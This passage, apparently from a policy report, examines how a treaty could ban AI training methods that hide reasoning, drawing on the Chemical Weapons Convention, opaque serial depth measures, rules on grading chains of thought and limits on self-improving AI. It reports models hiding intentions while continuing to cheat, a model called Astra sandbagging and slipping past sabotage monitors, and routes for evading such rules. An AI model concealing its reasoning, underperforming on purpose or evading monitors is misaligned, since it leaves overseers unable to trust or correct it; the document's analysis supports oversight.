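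AI has almost no such line, because engineers test a training method by training a model with it. An exemption for research would cover much of what the leading companies do. Without any exemption, safety researchers could not build small models with latent reasoning to learn how to read it. The CWC lets states make small amounts of nerve agent to test their defences, subject to the one-tonne cap, declarations and inspections. As a compromise, an AI treaty could similarly let researchers use a banned method to study oversight, at declared sites and up to a fixed amount of computing.

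### How states change the schedules

Amending the main text of the CWC is close to impossible if any member objects. Article XV requires a third of the members to support holding a conference, then a majority of all members to vote in favour, with none against. Every state that voted in favour must also ratify the amendment before it takes effect.

The schedules have a simpler procedure. Any member can send a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate it. The 41-state Executive Council has 90 days to recommend adopting or rejecting it. All members then have another 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation stands, and an approved change takes effect for every member, without ratification, 180 days after the Director-General announces it. If any member objects, the proposal goes to the next annual conference of all members, which can decide by a two-thirds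 majority of those voting if it fails to reach consensus.

This is a big advantage over agreements that require unanimity. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which a group of states coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use technology, works by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues mention accusations that Russia blocked updates to its control lists.

The members did not change the schedules for 23 years. During that time, publications alleged that Soviet scientists had developed Novichoks, nerve agents more toxic than those listed. In *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022), Alexander Kelle, who worked at the OPCW until 2019, recounts how the members came to add Novichoks to the schedules.

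| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Someone poisons Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England |
| 30 June 2018 | A second exposure in nearby Amesbury fatally poisons Dawn Sturgess |
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends their proposal |
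| 25 February 2019 | The Council rejects a separate Russian package of five additions |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the first decision and Burundi to the second |
| 27 November 2019 | The annual conference adopts the joint proposal and a reduced Russian one |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes take effect |

Several months passed before anyone used the procedure. In April 2018 Guatemala raised the possibility of an amendment, and Russia recommended that the Director-General draft one, but only a member state can make a formal proposal. Meanwhile the Director-General asked the Scientific Advisory Board for advice. In early July the board recommended considering changes to the schedules and noted that little information was available on the new agents.

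The objections caused a further delay. The Council had rejected the Russian package largely because one of its five elements, a group of 14 chemicals called formaldoximes, did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia eventually dropped that element, and the conference adopted the rest by consensus.

The change took effect 27 months after the Salisbury poisoning and 600 days after the formal proposal. If nobody had objected, the joint proposal could have taken effect in October 2019, about a year after its submission. The delay may be longer in national law. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) set 7 June 2020 as the date for all members, but the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) gives February 2021 as the date of entry into force for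 Canada, one of the sponsors.

The two proposals also described chemicals differently. The joint proposal defined families, in which several parts of the molecule can vary in length and shape. Kelle reports an estimate of 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> possible structures from one kind of variation alone, and no upper limit when other kinds are included. Critics complained that some of these substances might not be very toxic. The Russian text for the same two families covered only seven substances.

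The next attack showed the limits of both approaches. In August 2020, about ten weeks after the changes took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent of the same type. The agent combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not on any schedule, though using it was still illegal under Article II. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete, however long and sophisticated, and suggests that members reaffirm the general purpose criterion.

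### A dispute over purpose

A purpose clause also has gaps. In October 2002, Chechen militants took hundreds of people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces filled the building with an aerosol of anaesthetics related to fentanyl and then stormed it. More than 120 hostages died, mostly from the aerosol. The CWC allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and states disagreed for years about whether this included drugs that act on the central nervous system. *Biological and Chemical Security After COVID-19* recommended that each state adopt a moratorium on such weapons until the OPCW's members settled the question.

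On 1 December 2021 the members decided, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that using these chemicals in aerosol form is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. They based the rule on a visible feature of the act, the aerosol, which makes it impossible to control how much each person in a crowd inhales. They did not list fentanyl, which hospitals need, or try to determine what a police commander intends.

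This technique could also help drafters of an AI agreement, since inspectors can observe a feature of a training run more easily than a developer's motive. But the decision came 19 years after the theatre siege, and Russia voted against it.

### A similar structure for AI, and where it fails

Drafters could copy the CWC's structure for a ban on training methods. An annex would describe a few methods in technical terms, so that companies know what to declare and inspectors know what to look for. The treaty would also include a general clause, perhaps "No party shall train a model in order to prevent people from following its reasoning." This clause would cover variations designed to fall just outside the annex, the equivalent of the Navalny agent. Parties would use a scientific board and a procedure with deadlines to add new methods to the annex.

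The general clause would be much weaker than its chemical counterpart. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to fill a bomb with chlorine, but a company that adopts latent reasoning usually wants a faster or cheaper model, and the loss of readable text is a side effect. Google penalised its model's written reasoning by accident, so it would not have violated a clause about purpose.

Inspectors could not easily infer the purpose from the code either, because the same program can train a model for a study of oversight or for sale. Type and quantity reveal a secret stockpile of sarin, but they reveal much less about the purpose of a training run, because a serious safety experiment may need a model as large as the commercial ones.

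A clause about effects would avoid the question of motive: "No party shall train a model by a method that substantially reduces people's ability to follow its reasoning." But it would have the same timing problem as a capability ban, because someone would often have to measure the reduction in a finished model. In the CWC, the general clause is the prohibition and the schedules help to verify it. A method ban would have to rely much more on its annex, which would need to describe methods precisely enough for a company to tell whether a run is lawful before starting it.

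The quantity thresholds are also hard to transfer to AI training. They work for chemicals partly because a militarily useful stockpile is large and shrinks with use, whereas a single banned training run produces a model that its owner can copy indefinitely. The lethal dose of sarin also stays the same, while the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year.

The number of FLOP in a run is still the most practical measure, but it would need a rule against splitting, because a developer can stop a run, save the model and continue elsewhere. If the threshold were 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a developer could use twice that amount on one model through five runs of 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>, each continuing from the last and each below the threshold. The treaty should therefore count all the computing used to train a model, including the computing used for any earlier model it builds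 on.

Speed matters more for AI than for chemicals, since most of the ban would be in the annex. The Novichok proposal took 600 days. In that time, the computing needed for a given AI capability would fall about sixfold at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues assume, and about 44-fold at Epoch AI's best guess of the rate. Even an uncontested change would take a year. The board would also have to know about a method before proposing to list it, and companies keep their best methods secret, much as the Soviet Union did with the Novichoks.

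One remedy is temporary listing, which the United States uses against designer drugs that chemists alter slightly to escape the law. After 30 days' notice, the government can place a new substance under its strictest controls for up to two years while it decides on a permanent listing. An AI treaty could give its scientific board a similar power, with a temporary listing at first requiring only declarations. States would find this easier to accept than an immediate ban, because a mistaken listing would create paperwork but not stop any work. A permanent ban would then need a rule for training runs already under way, which can last for months and cost a great deal. The CWC's 180 days give chemical plants time to adjust, but in AI that could be long enough for a company to start and finish a run using the newly banned method.

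## Defining a ban on models that reason without words

Latent reasoning is a good first candidate for an annex of banned training methods, because researchers have already tried to define it mathematically. Google DeepMind published a measure in March 2026, and in September Redwood Research published a more specific version that comes close to a legal test. Drafters who use it must still decide what counts as readable text and where to set the ceiling, and the rule will miss some ways of hiding reasoning at any ceiling.

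### How a model can reason without words

An ordinary transformer with 60 layers can do only 60 layers of calculation before it has to output a token, which is a word or part of one. Coconut, a 2024 design from Meta, removes this limit by feeding the last layer's output directly back into the first. After a thousand such steps, a 60-layer model would have done 60,000 layers of calculation in sequence, and there would be no text for anyone to read until it gave its answer.

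Other designs keep something that looks like text. A model can learn extra tokens that correspond to no human word. It can also blend the numbers that represent several words, such as 60 per cent "train" and 40 per cent "bus", and take the blend as its next input. In a full-bandwidth transformer, the model writes ordinary text but passes internal numbers alongside it. A treaty that only required models to write out a chain of thought would allow this last design, even though the text might leave out most of the reasoning.

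A looped transformer, also known as a recurrent-depth model, sends its numbers through the same layers several times before it writes a token. Sixty layers used twice do as much consecutive calculation as 120 layers used once, with half as many weights. Some ordinary models are at least that deep, but using the same sixty layers a hundred times would amount to 6,000 layers. In one variant, layers at different depths share stored results from earlier tokens, so the hidden calculation can keep growing with every token the model writes. The word "looped" in a treaty would cover all of these designs, so drafters need a measure of how much a model can do between one readable token and the next.

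### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, a model it released two days later. According to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023, and did not deny that Astra uses recurrent depth. Hashim reasons that a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 would still have to write down much of its reasoning.

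Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (2026) reports that several experts were alarmed anyway, mainly because they feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until models' reasoning became completely opaque. In January, the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had already recommended that developers prefer, all else equal, architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, until researchers have other methods that offer similar insight.

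Companies might have to declare a figure like Pachocki's ratio under a treaty, since it reveals little about a model's design. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders could not convert the ratio into an actual depth or check it. Redwood thinks it plausible that OpenAI's best models just before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models without making Pachocki's statement false.

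### Counting hidden steps

Counting layers is an ambiguous way to measure depth because engineers can disagree about what a layer is, especially in a new architecture. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, instead borrow a measure from the theory of computation. They treat the model as a circuit of gates, each of which performs one simple operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Many gates can work at the same time, so the circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Adding eight numbers, for example, has a depth of 3, because the circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one.

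Different circuits can compute the same function, so the depth of a model is that of its shallowest equivalent circuit:

depth of a model = the minimum, over all circuits that compute the same function, of the longest path in the circuit

The circuit must also be of reasonable size. Otherwise, a gigantic table listing the right output for every possible input could replace any calculation, however long.

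Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit that does not pass through any point people can read, such as a written token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the counting with a tiny network that takes in one number, passes it through two layers of four units, and outputs one number. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and replaces any negative result with zero, which takes 2 steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four inputs by weights (1 step), adds the results (2 steps) and replaces any negative sum with zero (1 step), for a total of 4 steps. The output takes 3 steps, one to multiply and two to add. The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

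Suppose this network loops for three rounds, taking its own output as its next input. If nobody can read the number passed between rounds, the opaque serial depth is 27. If the network must instead write its result as a readable word after each round and start the next round from that word, the depth stays at 9. A model can therefore reason at length without increasing its opaque serial depth, as long as it reasons in text.

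For a full-sized transformer, Redwood gives an approximate formula:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, S is how many tokens it can take in, and each logarithm is rounded up. The logarithms appear because most of the work in a layer is adding up long lists. A model with 60 layers, 4,096 numbers per token and room for about a million tokens has a depth of 60 × (48 + 20 + 17) = 5,100. Looping through all the layers twice doubles the depth, and reasoning in the style of Coconut multiplies it by the number of hidden steps.

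| Model | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B, a small open model from Google | 1,954 |
| The 60-layer example | 5,100 |
| The same model, looped twice | 10,200 |
| Deepest open model that reasons in text | at most 17,000 |
| The 60-layer example with 1,000 hidden steps | 5,100,000 |

### What counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points one marks as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that "readable" has no clean definition and suggest two approaches. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning by looking at a given point. The other is to ask what training has optimised that point to do. A model that has learned to imitate human writing should use words roughly as people do, at least until other training changes how it uses them.

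Redwood turned the approach based on training into a set of conditions and calls the resulting measure NLS depth, short for "Natural-Language-rooted node"-Separated depth. A token counts as readable if:

- pre-training taught the model to produce material that people understand at that point, which can include code and images as well as text;
- the model can put out only tokens that got their meaning from that pre-training, apart from a few with an assigned meaning, such as a marker for the end of a text;
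- developers have not modified the model to treat the tokens as some other type of data;
- training does not adjust the token itself, as if it were one more internal number, to make it more useful to the next pass through the layers.

Coconut, invented tokens and blended words all fail because they use more than the tokens from pre-training. The condition about other types of data closes a loophole. Without it, a developer could build a latent-reasoning model and add a translator that turns its internal numbers into paragraphs of English and back. Every step would pass through English, but the words would only be a cipher for the numbers.

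Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do not affect these conditions. A company can therefore work out a model's depth before training starts, from the architecture, the training plan and how it intends to run the model. This is the main advantage for a treaty, because a finished model is hard to stop.

Redwood also specified that a gate may be any function that turns two 32-bit numbers into one, and that the circuit may have at most 10<sup>26</sup> gates. In Gemma3-1B, 22 of the 26 layers attend to only a short stretch of the preceding text, and each has a depth of 73. The other four attend to all of it, and each has a depth of 79. Choosing the output token adds 32 steps, for a total depth of 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954.

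For the same model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 4,490 by hand and 5,728 with an automatic calculator. These figures differ from Redwood's mostly because Redwood's gates can do more in one step. If a treaty gave a number without a counting method, counts of the same model could differ by a factor of three. Ratios depend less on the method. Google's largest Gemma 3 model is 2.6 times as deep as the smallest by both the hand counts and the calculator. Redwood therefore recommends that companies report a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, using the same method for both.

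All these figures are upper bounds, because finding the shallowest possible circuit is too hard in practice. A bound below a treaty's ceiling proves that a model complies, but a bound above it does not prove a violation, since someone might still find a shallower circuit. Putting the burden of proof on the developer, who knows the design best, would make sense. The calculator needs only the model's code and could clear most models in seconds. For the rest, a developer could submit a hand calculation, which takes several hours.

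### A draft entry and its ceiling

An entry in the annex might read: "No party shall train or run a general-purpose model whose opaque serial depth, in any configuration, exceeds fifty times that of Gemma3-1B." The annex would also explain how to calculate this depth and list the conditions text must meet to count as readable.

By Redwood's counting, this ceiling would be 97,700. No open model that reasons in text is deeper than 17,000, and Redwood would be surprised if any closed one were more than twice as deep as that. If past trends continue, the depth of ordinary transformers will grow by a factor of only about 1.22 a year, because developers mostly make models wider or let them write more. At that rate the deepest open models would reach the ceiling in almost nine years, or in about five if they were already twice as deep. The 60-layer model with 1,000 hidden steps would exceed it more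 than fiftyfold. A ceiling near this level would allow ordinary development and still cover any model that reasons at length in internal numbers.

The ceiling would be much less effective against looping. The 60-layer example could loop 19 times and remain legal. Lowering the ceiling to 35,000 would allow it only six loops, but ordinary open models would reach that limit in under four years, and some closed ones may already be close. Redwood considers even doubling a model's depth through looping significant, since that equals several years of normal growth. No single number separates looped models from ordinary ones, because a shallow model that loops a few times can have the same depth as a deep model that doesn't loop.

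The words "in any configuration" are necessary because some architectures allow the number of loops to vary. Otherwise, a company could train a model with four loops and run it with forty. The rule would therefore apply to inference as well as training, and inspectors would have to check how a company runs its models long after it has trained them.

Limiting the ban to "general-purpose" models exempts harmless specialised systems. For example, some image generators may pass along internal numbers as they refine a picture, but they do not plan or write code.

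### DiffusionGemma, a hard case

Google's DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, rather than writing one token after another. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens and a blend of the likely words for each position. The model's score depends almost entirely on whether people can read these intermediate states.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports a depth of 23,571 if the intermediate states count as readable, which is 1.1 times that of Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model that DiffusionGemma is based on. If they don't count as readable, the depth is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the ordinary model. These figures come from Google's calculator, which gives 5,728 for the reference model, Gemma3-1B. Under the draft entry, DiffusionGemma would be legal if the states count as readable,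 at 4 times the reference depth, and illegal if they don't, at 106 times. In normal use it stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would lower the higher figure to about 35 times, so the choice between maximum and typical depth could also determine whether the model is legal.

The evidence so far suggests the states are mostly readable. When Engels and colleagues restricted the blends to words that the model gave a probability above 3 per cent, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Even in the earliest revisions, more than 85 per cent of these words matched or resembled words that ended up in the same position or nearby, so they were recognisable as guesses at the final text. Automated monitors could also infer about as much from DiffusionGemma's output as from Gemma 4's.

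One experiment did reveal reasoning that was missing from the finished text. The researchers asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence but to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". Engels and colleagues warn that their results depend on details of DiffusionGemma's training, and that heavy reinforcement learning could make the internal states of later models much more opaque.

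Redwood classes DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model because it did not learn to produce blends of words in pre-training. This is probably the right starting point for a treaty. The tests by Engels and colleagues are informative, but they require a finished model, so regulators relying on them could not decide before training whether to allow a design. A scientific board could instead exempt a particular design after testing a small version, and review the exemption if the developer changes the training. Some useful and apparently harmless designs would still have to wait for permission.

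Other cases also need judgement. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, repeats a simple normalisation routine so often that it adds 12,200 steps to the longest path. Each run handles only 16 numbers and uses no weights, so it cannot hide any reasoning, and Redwood regards the high score as a flaw in its measure. Kimi-K3, another Chinese model, is deeper than usual because of an attention mechanism that carries information forward, which Redwood finds somewhat concerning.

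Drafters could reduce the need for judgement by dropping the conditions about training and limiting how much information a model may pass on at each step. Redwood considered such a rule, which would ban Coconut and DiffusionGemma but allow models to reason in invented tokens that no human understands. A developer might also get around the limit by having the model compute a great deal at once, store the results, and release them a little at a time.

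### What a depth ceiling misses

Redwood describes its measure as a good but imperfect proxy for how much hidden reasoning a model can do. It proposes that companies report the measure alongside direct tests of monitoring, but does not propose a ban. The measure's imperfections matter more for a treaty than for a voluntary report, because a company trying to stay just inside a legal limit will look for whatever the measure leaves out.

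The definition's largest omission, which is deliberate, is training that makes a model's chain of thought less informative without changing the model's depth. Reinforcement learning can turn the chain of thought into gibberish, but the depth stays the same because the tokens still come from a model that learned them from human text. Training a model to do several written steps in a single pass through its layers does not change the depth either, and grading the reasoning directly ordinarily does not. Redwood considered also requiring the text to remain legible, but nobody could check this before training. The requirement might also encourage companies to train their models to write tidy English that no longer reflects how they make decisions.

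Astra shows that moderate depth does not guarantee readable reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

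The cause of the decline is disputed. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) sees no evidence that looping is responsible and thinks that stronger models write shorter chains of thought because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. That explains the length of the text better than it explains the model's greater control over it. Redwood calls the cause unclear but says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. If looping caused the decline, a two- or threefold increase in depth was enough, and a treaty ceiling that leaves room for ordinary growth would not have prevented it. If something else did, limiting depth would not address the cause.

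Depth also misses some of the danger from groups of models. If a thousand deep models exchanged internal numbers instead of text, they could do far more hidden work than one such model, but the longest path through the group might be hardly any longer. Redwood suggests also measuring the total number of operations a system can perform without passing through readable text. Drafters could more simply forbid models from communicating with each other in internal numbers.

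Distillation leaves a different gap. Suppose a company trains a latent-reasoning model in a country outside the treaty, has it write out a million solutions to hard problems, and uses them to fine-tune an ordinary transformer. The new model complies with the draft entry because it has a low depth and writes in ordinary tokens. Redwood's conditions explicitly allow distillation, even from models whose written reasoning has become garbled. Yet the new model may learn things it could not have discovered by itself while people were watching its output. Redwood worries most that it might learn to hide messages in its chain of thought.

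The student still cannot carry out very long hidden calculations, so distillation would not completely defeat the purpose of the ban. But it would weaken the economic case for complying, because a company could get some of the benefits of a banned architecture without running one at home. The same problem would arise within the treaty if it let researchers build latent-reasoning models to study them, since someone could use those models as teachers.

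Redwood asks companies to disclose when they distil from high-depth models. A treaty could go further and ban developers from training on text they knowingly collected from a model above the ceiling. The word "knowingly" is needed because such text would also spread across the internet and end up in everyone's pre-training data. To enforce this rule, inspectors would need to know where a model's training data came from, because the finished model's architecture would look normal.

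## Defining bans on grading written reasoning and on AI-run AI research

A ceiling on depth would not affect a model that reasons in plain English but has learned to leave out anything incriminating, so drafters also need a rule on how developers grade written reasoning. For recursive self-improvement, they need one on how much of the research people must still do themselves. Neither practice has a natural unit of measurement. Drafters can still define the grading of reasoning quite exactly, but nobody has yet defined recursive self-improvement in terms a company could apply to its own work.

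### Direct, indirect and accidental pressure

A developer puts direct pressure on a model's reasoning by making the reward depend on what the reasoning contains. In 2025 OpenAI researchers tried this with a model that often cheated on programming tasks. A second model read the reasoning, and the first model lost its reward if it appeared to be planning to cheat. Light pressure made the model more capable and better behaved. But under heavy pressure it learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). The reasoning appears free of plans to cheat in both cases, so a developer can't easily tell when the pressure has become too heavy.

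Training can also put indirect pressure on written reasoning. For example, developers penalize long reasoning because every token costs money. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, minus 0.1 for every 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Two right attempts with 500 and 2,000 tokens earn 0.95 and 0.8, so training makes the short one more probable and the long one less. The grading program counts the reasoning tokens without reading them, but the model learns to leave out text it doesn't need to get the right answer, which may include remarks about its intentions.

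Even a grader that sees only the final answer has some influence on the written reasoning. The same weights produce both, so a model that learns not to mention shortcuts in its answers may also stop mentioning them in its reasoning. Innocent-looking reasoning also tends to lead to innocent-looking answers, so rewarding those answers reinforces the reasoning too. To avoid this influence entirely, a developer would have to give up reinforcement learning.

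Companies often grade written reasoning by accident, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all done so. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (May 2026), OpenAI reported no clear loss of monitorability in the affected models, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough of this pressure would damage monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found the evidence largely reassuring. The reviewer had seen an early draft, which OpenAI changed in response to criticism. The reviewer wants companies to have outsiders check whether their evidence supports such claims.

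An industry norm already exists for training on written reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers, all else equal, not to train chains of thought to "look nice" and, where appropriate, to train them only to improve outputs and actions. A treaty rule that depended on the developer's purpose in this way would be easy to evade, because a company could claim that any grading of the reasoning improves the output.

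### A clause on grading reasoning

A treaty could avoid the question of purpose with a clause such as "No party shall reward, penalise or select a general-purpose model's own attempts according to the content of its chain of thought."

The clause has a simple mathematical form. Let r(q, c, a) be the reward for an attempt with question q, chain of thought c and answer a. The strictest version of the rule requires that

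r(q, c, a) = r(q, c′, a) for every c and c′

The reward must stay the same if someone replaces the reasoning with any other text and keeps the answer. To test this, an inspector could give the grading program the same answer three times: with its original reasoning, with a paragraph of nonsense, and with a confession of cheating. If the scores differ by more than the grader's normal random variation, the reward depends on the reasoning.

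The strict version would also ban length penalties. A milder version would let the reward depend on the number of tokens in the reasoning but on nothing else about it.

| Practice | Strict version | Version that exempts length |
|---|---|---|
| Deducting reward when the reasoning mentions cheating | Forbids | Forbids |
| Rewarding each valid step | Forbids | Forbids |
| Rewarding reasoning that stays in one language | Forbids | Forbids |
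| Keeping only attempts with innocent-looking reasoning and fine-tuning on them | Forbids | Forbids |
| Deducting reward for each token of reasoning | Forbids | Allows |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning that people wrote | Allows | Allows |
| Grading only the final answer | Allows | Allows |

The milder version is probably better. Banning length penalties would make models more expensive to run, which would give every company a reason to oppose the treaty, and length penalties are a less direct threat than a grader that penalizes honesty. States could still require companies to declare any length penalties they use.

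Both versions forbid some practices that may be good for safety. One example is the small reward DeepSeek gave R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, because mixing languages had made the text harder to read. A more important example is process supervision, which rewards valid reasoning steps. The Frontier Model Forum notes that researchers have proposed it as a safety method, and that future work may show it is the right approach even if it makes reasoning less informative. A scientific board could grant exemptions for such methods. But if it exempted process supervision in general, a developer could define a "valid step" as one that does not mention cheating.

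Drafters must also define the chain of thought. An AI agent may work for hours, alternating between reasoning, running programs, taking notes and sending messages to other agents. If the treaty protected only the text that a company labels as reasoning, the company could have the model think in its notes and then grade the notes. The definition should therefore cover everything the model writes while it works, except the commands it sends to other software and the work it delivers. Some cases would remain unclear, such as comments in a computer program, which are part of the delivered work but which a model can also use to think.

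The clause also needs a rule for accidental grading. Counting every accident as a violation would tempt developers to hide the ones they found, but counting only deliberate grading would give them little reason to look for mistakes. A sensible compromise would excuse an accident if the developer reports it promptly and keeps the training record, but treat concealment as a violation.

No version of the clause covers the indirect effect of grading answers on written reasoning. To detect that effect, regulators would have to test finished models, perhaps with evaluations like the 13 in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). These tests would come only after training, but they would show whether the clause was achieving its purpose. Inspectors should keep any reasoning they read confidential. The Frontier Model Forum refrains from recommending that companies publish chains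 of thought, because publication would tempt them to clean up the text.

### What the 2026 calls would limit

Many people called for limits on recursive self-improvement in 2026, but they did not all mean the same thing. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers lack clear frameworks for thinking about its likely outcomes.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, defines recursive self-improvement in its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* as a process in which an AI system improves its own architecture, training or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, then uses the improved version to make further improvements. The institute expects this to develop gradually rather than in one breakthrough. It finds no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause, and its project aims partly to identify usable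 thresholds.

*When AI builds itself* (June 2026), from Anthropic's research institute, sets a much higher bar, requiring an AI system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously. Anthropic says this has not happened and is not inevitable. Gordon Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, uses the term more broadly, for AI that can "perfect and propagate itself" and may put its own survival first. A treaty would do better to treat survival and self-copying separately, since a system could improve its successors without copying itself or prioritizing its own survival.

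In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The request is for the ability to slow down, and it does not specify what would be slowed, by how much or when.

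AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which a group of civil society organisations issued on 24 September, goes further. The signatories want governments to limit recursive self-improvement until it can be done safely. They point out that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and want governments to use those limits to establish a common threshold that independent bodies can verify. Four days later, the Future of Life Institute's statement *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) called for pressure on companies to immediately limit the "use" of recursive self-improvement. That wording implies that companies already use it, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's definition.

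| Text | What it covers | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Security and Technology | A system that improves itself and uses the result to improve further | "Meaningfully more capable", with no measure yet |
| Anthropic | A system that builds its successor without people | Full autonomy |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Automated AI development | None |
| AI Safety Connect | Recursive self-improvement, undefined | For governments to set, starting from companies' limits |

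The think tank's definition arguably covers work already under way, because developers use models to improve the code that trains later models. Anthropic's definition covers nothing yet, and if it were law, a company could comply by having one employee make one real decision. It would also apply very late, because no one could break the rule until a system existed that could build its successor alone.

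Companies' own limits would not give governments a ready-made threshold either. For example, OpenAI's 2025 safety framework said one sign of full self-improvement was a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This measure is quantitative, but the parties would still have to agree on what a generation is, and they could confirm a violation only after months of very fast progress.

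### Coding help and AI-run research

In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson considers how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development, which anyone drafting a ban must do. The share of code written by AI is not enough to distinguish them. According to Anthropic, its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company adopted as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A treaty that capped the share at 50 per cent would ban the way Anthropic's engineers already work, even where a person decides exactly what the code should do.

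Anthropic's figures suggest that people now contribute mostly by choosing problems and judging results. In one experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

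In another test, Anthropic examined 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and a judge model compared the researcher's next step with Claude's suggestion. The best model of April 2026 did better 64 per cent of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. Human judgement still mattered, but there was no clear point at which AI went from assisting research to directing it.

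A limit based on speed would target the danger more directly, since the fear is that research will move too fast for people to oversee. But someone would have to estimate how fast the research would have gone without AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, attempted this for Anthropic in 2026. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR estimated that a year's improvement in Anthropic's benchmark scores would previously have taken two years, and attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. If an evaluator invited by the company gets a result this uncertain, inspectors from a rival country would struggle to prove a violation.

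Requiring humans to make certain decisions would be easier. A clause might read: "No party shall carry out a training run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP unless a named person has chosen its objective, approved its method and decided whether to use the result." Companies could comply without giving up AI coding tools, and inspectors could ask for the records. But a signed record would not prove that the person understood the proposal. If AI systems proposed 200 experiments a day and a careful review of each took half an hour, each day's proposals would require 100 hours of review. Anthropic says that human review of code has already become a bottleneck, so reviewers would be strongly tempted to approve proposals without reading them.

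The clause also does not cover research below the threshold. AI systems could run a million small experiments, discover a much better algorithm, and present it to a person for approval before the one large run.

Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI Begins to Build Itself"), a Chinese newspaper column, proposes graduated rules instead:

- Ordinary research help would face no extra limits.
- Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal would have to run in isolation, with logs.
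- Systems that form their own hypotheses and change their own structure would have limited resources and permissions, and would undergo outside testing.
- Systems that do most of the research would need a special licence and continuous auditing.
- Full recursive self-improvement without supervision would be banned in principle.

The column also recommends dividing up the research so that no single system proposes, makes and evaluates a change, and requiring people to approve every major change before use. This is more practical than trying to identify when self-improvement begins. The word "most" is still open to dispute, and dividing the work would achieve little if the proposing and evaluating systems were copies of the same model with the same blind spots.

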